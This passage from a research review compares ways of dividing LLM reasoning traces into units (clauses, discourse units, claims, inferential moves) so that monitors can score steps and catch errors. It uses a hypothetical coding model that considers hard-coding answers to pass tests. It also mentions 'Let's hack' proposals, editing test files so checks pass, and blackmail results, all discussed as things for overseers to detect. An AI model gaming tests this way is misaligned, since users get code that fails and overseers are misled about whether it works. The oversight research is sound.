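Researchers who split traces at blank lines can also check their findings by dividing the same traces another way. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* does this for a claim about entropy. It computes the average entropy of each blank-line step and reports that entropy in correct traces tends to change smoothly from one step to the next but is uneven over the trace as a whole. To test this, the researchers sampled five traces per question and compared the accuracy of the smoothest with that of the least smooth, and the accuracy of the most uneven with that of the least uneven.

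They then repeated the comparisons with cuts at words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", and again with fixed windows of 2,048 tokens. Three models and three mathematics contests gave nine comparisons for each measure. The researchers conclude that the pattern is robust, but the results are mixed:

| Boundaries | Smoother traces more accurate | More uneven traces more accurate |
|---|---|---|
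| Words such as "But" and "Wait" | 7 of 9, with 2 reversals | 4 of 9, with 2 ties and 3 reversals |
| Windows of 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9, with 9 ties | 8 of 9, with 1 reversal |

The nine ties probably occur because the study measures smoothness by counting changes between steps that lie more than three standard deviations from the average change. A set of fewer than eleven changes can't contain one that extreme, so with these windows any trace under about 22,500 tokens has a count of zero. The researchers treat the ties as consistent with their claim, but a measure that gives most traces the same score can't confirm it. Each contest also has only 30 questions, so several of the differences amount to one or two answers. The check somewhat supports the finding about smoothness when the boundaries follow meaning, but it gives much less support to the finding about unevenness.

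### Whether uncertainty marks a change in reasoning

Entropy boundaries are useful to an overseer only if they tend to fall where the reasoning changes direction. Cao and colleagues found that branches most often begin at words such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so", and interpret this as evidence that uncertainty follows the structure of the reasoning. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar entropy peaks at "wait" and "however". In the example trace, cutting the first sentence before "so" would separate the observation about the tests from the idea of hard-coding, whereas splitting by sentence or at blank lines keeps the two together.

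But Cao and colleagues' diagram of their method also shows branches at "is" and "on", which are hardly turning points. Even a connective may mark only a choice of wording, because entropy is calculated from probabilities, regardless of meaning. Suppose that after the first sentence of the example the model gives "But" a probability of 0.4, "However" 0.3, "Still" 0.2 and "Though" 0.1. The entropy is again 1.28, which is high enough for a boundary, yet all four words could introduce the same reminder of what the user asked for.

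An entropy threshold can also miss important decisions. If the model is equally likely to write "But", and reject hard-coding, or "So", and go ahead with it, the entropy is only 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two tokens. A threshold of 1.0 would therefore miss this decision about whether to cheat. A model that had learned to hard-code routinely might show even less uncertainty at that point. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* makes the related point that high entropy can reflect useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can reflect a sound conclusion or a premature commitment.

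Resampling from each of the likely words could distinguish these cases. If "But" and "However" lead to general code equally often, the choice between them was probably just wording, while a large difference between "But" and "So" would indicate a real decision. EDU-PRM already generates pairs of branches that would allow a rough version of this comparison, although Cao and colleagues use them to label training data. Entropy could help choose where to resample in a long trace, if the threshold were low enough to include choices between two words.

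## The case for clauses and discourse units

Linguists divided texts into units smaller than sentences long before language models wrote reasoning traces. They wanted to describe how the parts of a text relate to one another, and those relations often hold within a single sentence. Carlson and Marcu's *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual* (2001) illustrates this with a news item about Xerox. A writer can say in one sentence that Xerox's income grew and in the next that this earned mixed reviews from analysts, or can join the second point to the first with "which earned mixed reviews" or "earning mixed reviews". All three versions make the same connection, but only the first uses two sentences.

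The same applies to reasoning traces. If the example trace had begun "The tests only check three lists. So I could hard-code the answers", it would have four sentences instead of three, with no change in the reasoning. Dividing it into clauses gives the same units either way.

Clauses don't completely remove the dependence on wording. A fourth version of the Xerox item, in which the growth itself "earned mixed reviews", fits into one clause. Carlson and Marcu accept that any rule involves compromises. They chose the clause because it balanced fine detail with units that annotators could identify consistently.

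### Rhetorical Structure Theory and its smallest units

Their manual builds on *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988), which describes how a text is organised mainly in terms of relations between its parts. In most relations, one part, the nucleus, is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it or adds to it.

*Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis* (Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson, 1989) gives the example of a letter praising a tax program. The nucleus states that the program really works, and the satellite reports that the program's result matched the letter writer's own calculation. The relation between them is Evidence, which applies when readers might doubt the nucleus, will find the satellite credible, and will believe the nucleus more after understanding the satellite. Two linked parts form a larger span, which can be related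 to other spans in the same ways, until a single tree covers the whole text.

The smallest pieces in this tree are elementary discourse units, or discourse units for short. Mann and colleagues say that a unit could in principle be any size, from a word to a paragraph or more, but in practice they use clauses, with some exceptions. A clause that serves as the subject or object of a verb stays with the clause around it, because it is grammatically part of that clause and has no relation of its own to the rest of the text.

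Carlson and Marcu needed more detailed rules because several people were annotating 385 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. Applied to sentences that a coding model might write, their main rules work as follows:

| Construction | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause with a word such as "because" | Split | [The code is slow] [because it sorts the list twice.] |
| Coordinated clauses, even with a shared subject | Split | [The function sorts the list] [and returns the first item.] |
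| Coordinated verbs with a shared object | Keep together | [The function sorts and returns the list.] |
| Clause as subject or object of a verb | Keep together | [Sorting the list means losing the original order.] |
| Infinitive that completes a verb | Keep together | [I need to sort the list.] |
| Infinitive that states a purpose | Split | [I'll sort the list] [to find the duplicates.] |
| What a named source says or thinks | Split | [The user said] [the list may be empty.] |
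| Relative clause that contains a verb | Split | [The user asked for code] [that works on any list.] |
| Phrase that opens with a strong connective | Split | [The program stops] [as a result of an empty list.] |

The rules on attribution and purpose are exceptions to the general rule for verbs and their complements, and both are useful for studying reasoning traces.

Attribution covers verbs of speaking and thinking, such as "say", "think", "know" and "suppose". Carlson and Marcu split off what follows the verb if the text identifies the source and the content is a clause without an infinitive. "The user said the list may be empty" therefore has two units, while "The user asked me to check the list" has one. "I think the answer is 17" also has two. This split helps a researcher measure what a hedge contributes, because deleting "I think" leaves the same assertion unhedged. Deletion works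 less well for "I don't know whether the list is sorted", because it leaves the fragment "whether the list is sorted".

A "to" clause expresses purpose, and so starts a new unit, if "in order to" can replace "to". Carlson and Marcu's example concerns officials suspected of conspiring to cover up their accounting to evade taxes. The cover-up completes the verb "conspiring", so it stays in the same unit as the verb, but the tax evasion is the purpose and starts a new unit. An overseer may want this division. If a model writes "I'll edit the test file to make the check pass", the first unit describes an action that could be legitimate, and the second gives a reason to object to it.

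These distinctions can be difficult to apply. Shahmohammadi, Veisi and Darzi (2021), in *Persian Rhetorical Structure Theory*, used the same manual for Persian newspaper articles and found that most problem cases involved deciding whether a verb takes a clause as its complement. They looked verbs up in reference works and sometimes had to rely on intuition. For English, Braud, Lacroix and Søgaard (2017), in *Cross-lingual and cross-domain discourse segmentation of entire documents*, report that their program made most of its errors on "to" and "and".

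### Why the example trace has five units or six

Carlson and Marcu's rules divide the example trace into six units:

> [The tests only check three lists,] [so I could hard-code the answers.] [But the user asked for code] [that works on any list.] [Sorting first puts duplicates side by side,] [so I'll start there.]

"Sorting first" stays in the same unit as "puts" because it is the subject of that verb. Mann and colleagues would find five units, since they keep a restrictive relative clause (one that specifies which thing the writer means) with the clause that contains it, so the third and fourth units become one.

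The better count depends on the purpose. Six units allow a more precise attribution test, because the words "that works on any list" contain the reason not to hard-code. A researcher can delete them and still have a grammatical sentence, "But the user asked for code." Five units are easier to monitor, because nobody can judge "that works on any list" without knowing what it describes.

The six-unit convention is also more sensitive to wording. If the model had written "But the user asked me to make the code work on any list", the sentence would be one unit under both conventions.

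Splitting off relative clauses can also break a unit in two, as in "The method that I tried first fails on empty lists", where "that I tried first" interrupts the main statement. *SciDTB* (Yang and Li, 2018), which applies Carlson and Marcu's guidelines to scientific abstracts, connects the two halves with the label "Same-unit". Shahmohammadi and colleagues used this label 873 times in a corpus of 5,789 units. Such units are awkward to resample, because a researcher can't replace "The method … fails on empty lists" and keep the words in the middle.

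Yang and Li explain that discourse units are defined by meaning and clauses by grammar. So clause rules are a practical way to find discourse units, but they sometimes put the boundary in the wrong place.

### Starting from the connective

In the Penn Discourse Treebank, another large annotated collection of *Wall Street Journal* text, annotators look for connectives such as "but" and "because" and mark the two stretches of text that each one links, rather than first dividing the whole text. They call these stretches the connective's arguments, whether or not they argue for anything. They also mark some relations that have no explicit connective. Yang and Li point out that this scheme leaves out the overall organisation of the text.

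In the example trace, the first "so" links "The tests only check three lists" to "I could hard-code the answers". "But" links "I could hard-code the answers" to the user's request. The hard-coding clause therefore belongs to two relations, and the connectives lie outside the arguments they join. An annotator could also include the whole first sentence in the argument before "But", if the contrast seems to depend on it.

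This approach suits an overseer who wants to know what a model is rejecting when it writes "but". It is harder to use for scoring every part of a trace, because the arguments can overlap and may leave some text out. Discourse units avoid both problems because they cover each part of the text once.

### Units defined by their role in an argument

Discourse units can be too small for the study of arguments. For example, "The user asked for code" and "that works on any list" together make one objection to hard-coding, so a reader gains little from separating them. Researchers in argument mining therefore use argumentative discourse units, each of which has a single role in an argument and is bordered by text that has a different role or none.

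The computational linguists Andreas Peldszus and Manfred Stede start from elementary discourse units, discard those irrelevant to the argument, and join neighbouring ones that share a role. A phrase smaller than a clause can also be a unit if it makes a point by itself. Stede, Afantenos and colleagues have since added discourse structure annotations to 112 short argumentative texts whose arguments were already annotated, so researchers can compare the two sets of annotations.

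The number of argumentative units depends on the question at issue. If the question is how the model should write the program, the example trace has five: an observation about the tests, the option of hard-coding, the objection, a fact about sorting and the resulting plan. If the question is only whether the model should hard-code, the sentence about sorting has no role and three units remain. The narrower question may suit a monitor looking for cheating, but it would leave a researcher measuring attribution with no score for the sorting plan, even if that plan strongly affected the final code.

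### How much sentences miss in the AURC corpus

*Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues, 2019) reports how often sentences and arguments fail to match. Its corpus, AURC, contains 8,000 sentences from web pages on eight controversial topics, including nuclear energy and school uniforms. Crowd workers marked the words in each sentence that supported or opposed the topic. A valid span had to grammatically complete the template "[topic] should be supported/opposed, because …". Most spans were therefore clauses, though some were phrases such as "risky animal experiments", an argument against cloning.

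The workers' annotations yielded 4,973 argument segments in 4,500 argumentative sentences, or 10.5% more segments than sentences. The difference ranged from 7.7% for cloning to 15.2% for school uniforms. Trautmann and colleagues classify 750 of the sentences (16.7%) as combinations of segments, with up to five segments in one sentence.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the other 3,750 sentences have one segment each, only 1,223 segments remain for the 750 combinations, so at least 277 combinations can have only one. The researchers merged consecutive segments with the same stance, which may explain the discrepancy. Whether or not it does, 16.7% probably overstates how many sentences contain separate arguments in the final corpus. Sentences that argue both for and against a topic are much rarer. Trautmann and colleagues mention 43 in a training set of 4,200 sentences and 48 in another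 of 4,000.

The bigger problem with using sentences is the extra text they include. Only 69.9% of the tokens in argumentative sentences belong to an argument. If an overseer labels the whole sentence as an argument, the label is wrong for about three tokens in ten. If researchers delete the sentence to see what the argument contributed, they also delete words that aren't part of the argument.

Smaller units may also help where sentence boundaries are unreliable, as they often are around formulas and code. Trautmann and colleagues tested this by joining all the sentences on a topic and giving their models windows of text that usually crossed sentence boundaries. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted segments that are right with the share of true segments the model finds. On familiar topics, F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.59 for a model trained on argument spans,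 and from 0.57 to 0.24 for one trained on whole-sentence labels.

### Why essays and web pages may be a poor guide

None of these corpora consists of reasoning traces. Trautmann and colleagues used a classifier to select sentences that were likely to contain arguments, so the proportions don't even describe web pages in general. Their annotators also knew the topic in advance and had to decide only whether a span supported or opposed it. A trace, by contrast, may move from one question to another, and the text outside an argument may include the calculation that produces the answer.

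Persuasive essays, such as those Stab and Gurevych annotated, also differ from reasoning traces because a student usually argues for a position chosen beforehand, whereas a model may try several positions and abandon most of them. Mann and colleagues assume that a text seems unified because readers see all its parts as contributing to a single purpose. A long trace with several failed approaches fits this assumption less well. Their definition of Evidence also depends on what a reader might doubt, and it isn't obvious whose doubts would count in a trace that a model writes while working toward an answer.

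These objections mainly affect relations and argumentative roles. The grammatical rules for clauses apply to any English prose, so they should carry over to the prose in a trace, though not to its formulas.

### What smaller units gain and what they cost

Splitting a sentence such as "x should be 17, but I should double-check" into clauses gives the result and the doubt separate scores. Suppose 17 is wrong and, before writing the sentence, the model has a 60% chance of reaching the correct answer. Stating the result lowers the chance to 30%, and deciding to check raises it back to 60%. On the advantage measure that Du and colleagues use, the two clauses score −0.30 and +0.30, while the whole sentence scores zero. An overseer who looked only at sentence scores would conclude that nothing important had happened.

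To measure this properly, the researcher has to cut before the comma. A comma after "17" already suggests that the model will add something, which could make the check more likely in every continuation.

The main disadvantage of clauses is that many depend on their neighbours. "And returns the first item" has no subject, and "to make the check pass" leaves out what the model is going to do. A monitor can get around this by scoring each clause using the whole sentence as context. The problem is harder to solve for attribution, because deleting one clause can leave another without its subject.

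Even when the text left after a deletion is grammatical, it may not make sense. Stede, in *RST Revisited*, gives the example of a writer who says that tomorrow's weather will be nice, that they heard the forecast on the radio, and that a picnic is therefore possible. Without the statement about the weather, the remark about the radio has nothing to support. Mann and Thompson use deletion to distinguish nuclei from satellites, because a text is usually more coherent without its satellites than without its nuclei. In leave-one-out removal, a nucleus could therefore get a high score partly because deleting it makes the surrounding text incoherent. Deleting whole sentences can cause the same problem, but smaller units create more opportunities for it.

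The measurement is needed because nuclei may not be the important parts of a trace. Mann and colleagues describe an analyst's decisions as judgements of what is plausible, and Stede argues that the idea of a nucleus combines several kinds of prominence. What a reader finds central may not change the model's answer, as Macar and colleagues found with sentences about self-preservation.

Analyzing smaller units also takes more computation. Counts reported by Braud and colleagues imply about 2.4 discourse units per sentence in *Wall Street Journal* articles, 1.9 in instruction manuals, 1.7 in product reviews, and 1.3 in a mixed collection of interviews, news and guides. At these rates, the average trace in *Thought Anchors*, which has 144 sentences, would have about 190 to 350 units. Resampling each one 100 times would take roughly 19,000 to 35,000 continuations instead of 14,400. The number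 of possible links between units would rise from about 10,000 to as many as 60,000. The true figures could be lower, because sentences in traces are often short.

A researcher could generate fewer continuations by resampling sentences first and dividing only the high-scoring ones into clauses. If 20 sentences scored highly and averaged 2.4 units each, this would require 28 extra cuts, or 2,800 more continuations. But it would miss the sentence about 17, which would score low because the effects of its two clauses cancel out.

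## The case for claims

Sentences, paragraphs and clauses are stretches of text, whereas a claim is the proposition that a stretch of text expresses. "The tests only check three lists" and "There are just three lists in the tests" make the same claim in different words. A single sentence can also contain more than one claim. For example, "The tests only check three lists and none of them is empty" contains two.

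*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to analyse how models solve logic puzzles. Its method records each appearance of a claim as a pair *(c, i)*, where *c* is the claim and *i* is the number of the sentence that states it. If a model writes in sentence 4 that a cell contains a 9 and repeats this in sentence 30, the trace has two appearances of one claim, and the method links them as a restatement. A short passage can also contain many claims. Stating the solution of a 9×9 Sudoku takes 81, one for each cell.

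The main argument for claims is that an overseer monitoring a reasoning trace has to judge whether something is true to detect a factual or logical error, and only a proposition can be true or false. The clause "that works on any list" is neither true nor false, and a paragraph may contain both true and false statements.

A claim also stays the same when it is worded differently. If one model writes "x must be 17" and another writes "that leaves 17 for x", an overseer can count both as the same error. This is less convenient for attribution, because a claim may remain in the trace after a researcher deletes one of the sentences that state it.

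The same words can also state different claims at different times. For example, "There is already a 4 in column 5" may be false early in a puzzle and true later. Berdoz and colleagues left such claims unverified because keeping track of the partly filled grid was too unreliable. On average, these unverified claims made up less than 15% of all claims for every model and puzzle size.

### Splitting and rewriting

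Turning text into claims usually takes two operations. Decomposition splits compound statements into atomic claims, each of which makes a single point. Decontextualisation rewrites a claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) judge a decomposition by its coverage, coherence and atomicity. Their example is the inaccurate sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A list of claims that leaves out "Babbage was a food critic" lacks coverage. A list that includes "Babbage was an engineer" lacks coherence, because the sentence doesn't mention engineering. The claim "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" isn't atomic, because it combines a nationality with an occupation.

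*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which concerns how much confidence to place in an AI agent's work, sets a stricter standard. The parts *G₁* to *Gₘ* must together be equivalent to the original claim *G*:

*G ≡ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₘ*.

For a coding agent, the parts might be that it has resolved the reported bug and that it has introduced no new defects. The original claim is true if and only if both parts are true.

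The four claims in the example trace (about the tests, hard-coding, the user's request and sorting) don't meet this standard. All four can be true whether or not the model goes on to cheat. They also omit the word "but", which shows that the user's request counts against hard-coding. An extractor could add a fifth claim, "The user's request is a reason not to hard-code the answers", but the model never wrote that, so the claim would be partly the extractor's interpretation.

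Rewriting a sentence to stand alone also involves interpretation. "The tests only check three lists" has to become something like "The tests for the function that removes duplicates check only three lists", which is easy. Other sentences lack clear enough context, and the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets a model answer "Cannot be decontextualized".

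A rewriting model may also silently correct a mistake. If a trace contained the claim that sorting *removes* duplicates, a capable extractor might write that sorting puts them side by side, and the monitor would then approve a claim that isn't in the trace. To prevent this, the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires the extractor to copy claims exactly, however implausible. The prompt also requires standalone sentences, which sometimes conflicts with exact copying. For example, the extractor can't make "It removes them" stand alone without changing the words.

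### What fact-checking research found

Most evidence about claims comes from fact-checking, where researchers split a text into claims and check each one against a source. FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, is the percentage of claims in a text that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Wanner and colleagues tested how much this percentage depends on how the text is split. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split the same texts into claims in several ways.

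The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, although the biographies never changed. It varied because each claim counts equally, so a statement gets more weight when it is split into more claims. For example, a model might describe its program in two sentences: "The function sorts the list, compares neighbouring items and returns one copy of each. It keeps the items in their original order." Only the first sentence is true. If each sentence is one claim, the source supports one of two claims, or 50%. If the first sentence is split into three claims, the source supports three of four, or 75%.

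Finer splitting doesn't always raise the score, because dividing a false statement into several false claims lowers it. The coarsest method that Wanner and colleagues tested produced about 20 claims per biography and the finest about 44, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%.

Most of the range comes from one poor method, which extracted claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about two university degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without this method, the scores range only from 33.0% to 35.3%. A bad decomposition can also change which model looks best. GPT-4's biographies ranked third with this method but first with every other.

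The percentage of true claims is a poor summary for monitoring, because one false claim may matter more than many true ones. An overseer could instead reject a passage if any of its claims fails. Padding with true claims would then have no effect, but the checker's mistakes would accumulate. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 19% of true sentences that contain four claims.

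Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, tested this stricter rule on a benchmark that combines ten datasets, mostly of statements by language models paired with documents. Each statement typically split into two to four claims, so checking took two to four times as many checks. GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported statements, rose by 0.3 percentage points, while the change for seven specialised checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The researchers advise against splitting statements until it clearly improves accuracy.

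Rewriting statements so that they stand alone didn't help either. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the statements, depending on the dataset, but its own accuracy as a checker stayed the same and no specialised checker improved. Tang and colleagues suggest that the checkers could often infer the missing context from the documents. A monitor that reads a claim together with the rest of the trace could infer the context from the trace, so it might not need the claim rewritten.

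These results are evidence against using claims to detect errors, but not against using them to locate errors. One statement in the study says, in part, that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagrees only about labour. Checking the sentence as a whole shows that it contains an error, while checking its four claims separately shows that the error is the supposed disagreement about weather. The accuracy figures don't measure this benefit.

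*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) explains why earlier studies disagreed about splitting statements into claims. Short claims are easier to check, but each extra claim is another chance for the extractor to lose context or for a search to return the wrong evidence. Weak checkers gain more from the simpler claims than strong ones do. Splitting each Wikipedia statement into about four claims raised a weak checker's accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%.

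Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o divide passages of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For six-sentence passages, it rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with two claims, then fell to 0.68 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no greater than the number of sentences. This favours units of at least a sentence. However, some of the losses probably came from searching for evidence, which a monitor wouldn't need to do when checking a trace against its own earlier steps.

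### Keeping the context attached

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep the precision of atomic claims without losing context. Their example is the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If this is one claim, a wrong year makes all of it wrong. If the population figure is a separate claim, nobody can tell which year or territory it refers to.

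TriQua represents the statement as a core of subject, relation and object (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The checker receives the core and both qualifiers together but can mark each one wrong separately. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores two out of three. In the example trace, "The user asked for code" could be the core and "any list" a qualifier. Carlson and Marcu's rules split this sentence at almost the same place, but TriQua checks the two parts together.

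TriQua's scores for 157 biographies by ChatGPT differed from human scores by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, depending on the model that ran it. The difference was 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore, which keeps such details inside whole-sentence claims. The human scores were percentages of atomic facts, which may favour a method that counts small pieces.

Checking a short statement without dividing it was still the best way to decide whether it was supported. With the largest model, this reached an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua. With a smaller model the gap was wider, at 87.6% to 83.5%. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger attribute much of the difference to TriQua's strictness, since one rejected part is enough to reject the whole statement.

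### Checking claims in a reasoning trace

A fact-checker can usually compare a claim with an outside source. In a trace, the evidence for a claim is often an earlier claim, which may be wrong. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which judges each claim only from earlier claims that have passed the same check.

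ARES starts with base claims, such as the facts in the user's question. A language model then estimates the probability that these entail the first claim in the trace. ARES keeps that claim as a premise with the same probability, moves to the next claim, and continues to the end. It repeats the whole process many times and averages the results. The score for the *k*th claim, *cₖ*, is

*τₖ = Σ_α Pr(α) · E(C(α), cₖ)*,

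where *α* is one possible selection of the earlier claims, *Pr(α)* is the probability that ARES keeps exactly that selection, and *E(C(α), cₖ)* is the probability that the selected claims entail *cₖ*.

Suppose a reasoning trace starts from the premise that the tests check three lists. It concludes that the tests cover every kind of list, and then that any code that passes them will work on any list. The premise gives the first conclusion little support, so the language model checking the trace assigns it a probability of 0.1. It assigns the second a probability of 0.95 with the first as a premise and 0.2 without it. The second conclusion's score is therefore 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.28. A checker that assumed all the earlier text was true would score it 0.95.

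You et al. tested ARES on artificial proofs in which a missing rule makes later steps unsound. With GPT-4o-mini estimating the probabilities, ARES reached an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. It had little or no advantage on two datasets of more natural reasoning. On PRMBench it scored 0.640, compared with 0.643 for a model that judged the whole chain at once. On DeltaBench it scored 0.708, compared with 0.699 for a checker that trusted all earlier claims. You et al. point out that errors carry forward less often in these datasets, and that annotators didn't always mark the ones that do.

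ARES also gives little guidance on what the unit should be. It needs claims that have already been separated, and it can't find an error inside one. You et al. allow a claim to be anything from an atomic statement to an entire proof, so an overseer could run ARES on sentences or paragraphs just as easily.

Berdoz and colleagues extract claims from real traces using fixed patterns and a language model. They link each claim to its source sentence and use a program to check it against the puzzle's rules and solution. In one puzzle, they compared 10 failed attempts with 35 successful ones of similar size. About 78% of the claims in failed attempts were correct, compared with 90% in successful ones, and the first false claim came about half as far into the chain of deductions as in successful ones. This shows how claims can help locate errors in a trace, though the method relies on puzzles with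 known solutions and a separate list of claim types for each puzzle.

### Plans, questions, doubts and suppositions

Much of a trace is neither true nor false. It may contain plans ("I'll start there"), questions ("Should I hard-code the answers?") and suppositions ("Suppose the list is empty"). You and colleagues define a claim as the assertion of a proposition, but one of their sample claims, "Let the numerator be x", doesn't assert one. No earlier statement could entail it, so a strict checker would mark a harmless choice of notation as an error.

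A monitor that extracted only claims could discard the plans and expressions of uncertainty that scored highest in *Thought Anchors*, as well as proposals such as "Let's hack", which are among the clearest signs of misbehaviour.

Defenders of claims can reply that an extractor could restate this text as claims about the model:

| Words in the trace | Restated as a claim | What the restatement changes |
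|---|---|---|
| "I'll start there." | The model intends to sort the list first. | It attributes an intention to the model, where the trace only announces an action. |
| "Should I hard-code the answers?" | The model is considering hard-coding the answers. | It treats the question as a live option, though the model may have raised it only to dismiss it. |
| "Wait, is that right?" | The model doubts its last result. | It decides what "that" refers to, and treats what may be a stock phrase as real doubt. |
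| "Suppose the list is empty." | The model supposes that the list is empty. | It no longer shows which later statements depend on the supposition. |

It isn't obvious how to verify the restated plan. If the sentence in the trace is enough evidence, checking the claim only tests whether the extractor read the sentence correctly. If the claim is about what the model intends, the overseer needs evidence from outside the sentence. A model that writes "I'll start there" and then hard-codes the answers may have changed its plan, or the sentence may never have reflected its plan. Macar and colleagues' blackmail results are a reason not to assume that a stated motive is the real one.

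A plan can also be restated as a prediction, such as "The model will sort the list first", which an overseer can check against the finished code. A mismatch is worth noticing, but it isn't necessarily an error, because the model may have found a better method after making the plan.

Restatement works best for suppositions. "Suppose the list is empty. Then the loop never runs" can become "If the list is empty, the loop never runs", which is true or false and adds nothing to the trace. But the extractor has to find where the supposition stops applying. Berdoz and colleagues face this difficulty when a model assumes something to refute it. They don't count the assumption as an error if the trace explicitly presents it as leading to a contradiction, but they apply this rule cautiously because it depends on finding the limits of each assumption.

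Another approach is to have the model write claims from the start. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a format in which every step is an atomic claim that cites its evidence, and only verified steps count towards the answer. This avoids having to extract claims afterwards, but a model following the format has no natural place to write "Let's hack", so the overseer might lose the most revealing text.

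It seems better to keep the content and record separately whether the model asserts, plans, questions or supposes it. The content of "Let's hack the tests" would then be hacking the tests, and its label would be "proposal", so nobody would have to decide whether it was true. However, the labels have to come from the model's wording, so an overseer who uses them still needs to know which sentence or clause each piece of content came from.

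## The case for inferential moves

A list of claims leaves out how a model gets from one claim to the next. Suppose two models both notice that the tests check only three lists. One writes "so I could hard-code the answers", and the other writes "so passing them won't prove much". Both reach a true conclusion from the same true claim. To tell which model is closer to cheating, an overseer has to look at how each one uses the claim.

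An inference can also be bad when every claim around it is true. Suppose a model writes "The code passes all three tests, so it works on any list", and the code does work on any list. A monitor that checked the two claims separately would approve both, even though passing three tests doesn't prove that the code works on every list. The same reasoning will eventually lead the model to trust code that fails. People who favour inferential moves as units therefore want overseers to examine the steps between claims as well as the claims themselves.

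### Data, claims and warrants

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), distinguishes two ways to challenge an assertion. A challenger can ask "What have you got to go on?", which calls for facts, or what Toulmin calls data. A challenger who accepts the data can still ask "How do you get there?" More data won't answer that, because the same question applies to them. The answer has to be a warrant, Toulmin's term for a general rule that permits the step. In one of his examples, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

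People usually state their data and leave their warrants implicit. But a warrant covers every argument of the same type, so an overseer can use it to predict how a model is likely to reason in other cases. In the example trace, the model decides against hard-coding after recalling what the user asked for. The warrant could be that a programmer should do what the user wants, or that a user who wants general code will probably try other lists and notice the cheating. The trace is consistent with both. A model reasoning from the first would write general code even if nobody were going to check it, while a model reasoning from the second might not.

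Warrants also differ in strength. Toulmin notes that some let us conclude that something is necessarily so, and others only that it is probably or presumably so. If a function has passed a thousand random tests, we can reasonably conclude that it probably works on any list, but not that it must. A monitor that examines the move can flag the overstatement even if the function turns out to work.

### Inference as a separate kind of node

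*Towards an argument interchange format* (Chesñevar, McGinnis and colleagues, 2006) makes a similar distinction. It proposes the Argument Interchange Format, which is meant to let different programs exchange arguments and represents an argument as a network with two kinds of node. Information nodes hold contents, such as claims. Scheme nodes hold applications of a general pattern of reasoning, which can be an inference, a conflict or a preference. An arrow can't run directly from one information node to another, because Chesñevar and colleagues hold that the connection always has some rationale, which a scheme node has to represent.

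The example trace could have four scheme nodes:

| Type of scheme node | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Inference | The small number of tests, and the possibility of hard-coding |
| Conflict | Hard-coding, and the user's request for code that works on any list |
| Preference | The user's request, and hard-coding, which ranks below it |
| Inference | The effect of sorting, and the plan to sort first |

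The word "but" in the trace expresses both the conflict and the preference. Separating them is useful for monitoring because a model that identified the same conflict and prioritized passing the tests would have the same information nodes but the opposite preference.

The format also lets a critic attack an inference directly. A critic can object that three tests are too few to show that code works on any list, without denying that the code passed the tests or even that it works. With text units alone, an overseer would have to attach this objection to one of two clauses that may both be true.

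However, a scheme node can't stand alone, because it always relates at least two things. A researcher studying inferential moves still has to decide what contents they connect, and so needs some way to divide the text.

### Carroll's regress

A defender of claims might reply that an overseer can write each warrant down as one more claim. Lewis Carroll published an argument against this in *Mind* in 1895. It drew no replies in his lifetime, but Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, say it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic.

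In the dialogue, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept two premises from a proof by Euclid:

- *A*: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- *B*: Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise doesn't yet accept the conclusion *Z*, that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force it to do so by logic. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, *C*, which states that if *A* and *B* are true, *Z* must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write *C* in a notebook, but still doesn't accept *Z*. Achilles then needs another premise, and another after that:

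*C: (A ∧ B) → Z*

*D: (A ∧ B ∧ C) → Z*

*E: (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D) → Z*

Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

Carroll's dialogue supports a distinction between accepting a rule as a premise and following it. That is enough for choosing units, though an editor's note to one online edition goes further and takes the problem to show that no logical inference can be justified. Even if an extractor adds the claim that the user's request is a reason not to hard-code the answers, the list of claims still doesn't capture the inference. A model could write that exact sentence and then hard-code the answers anyway, and its list would match that of a model that acted on the reason.

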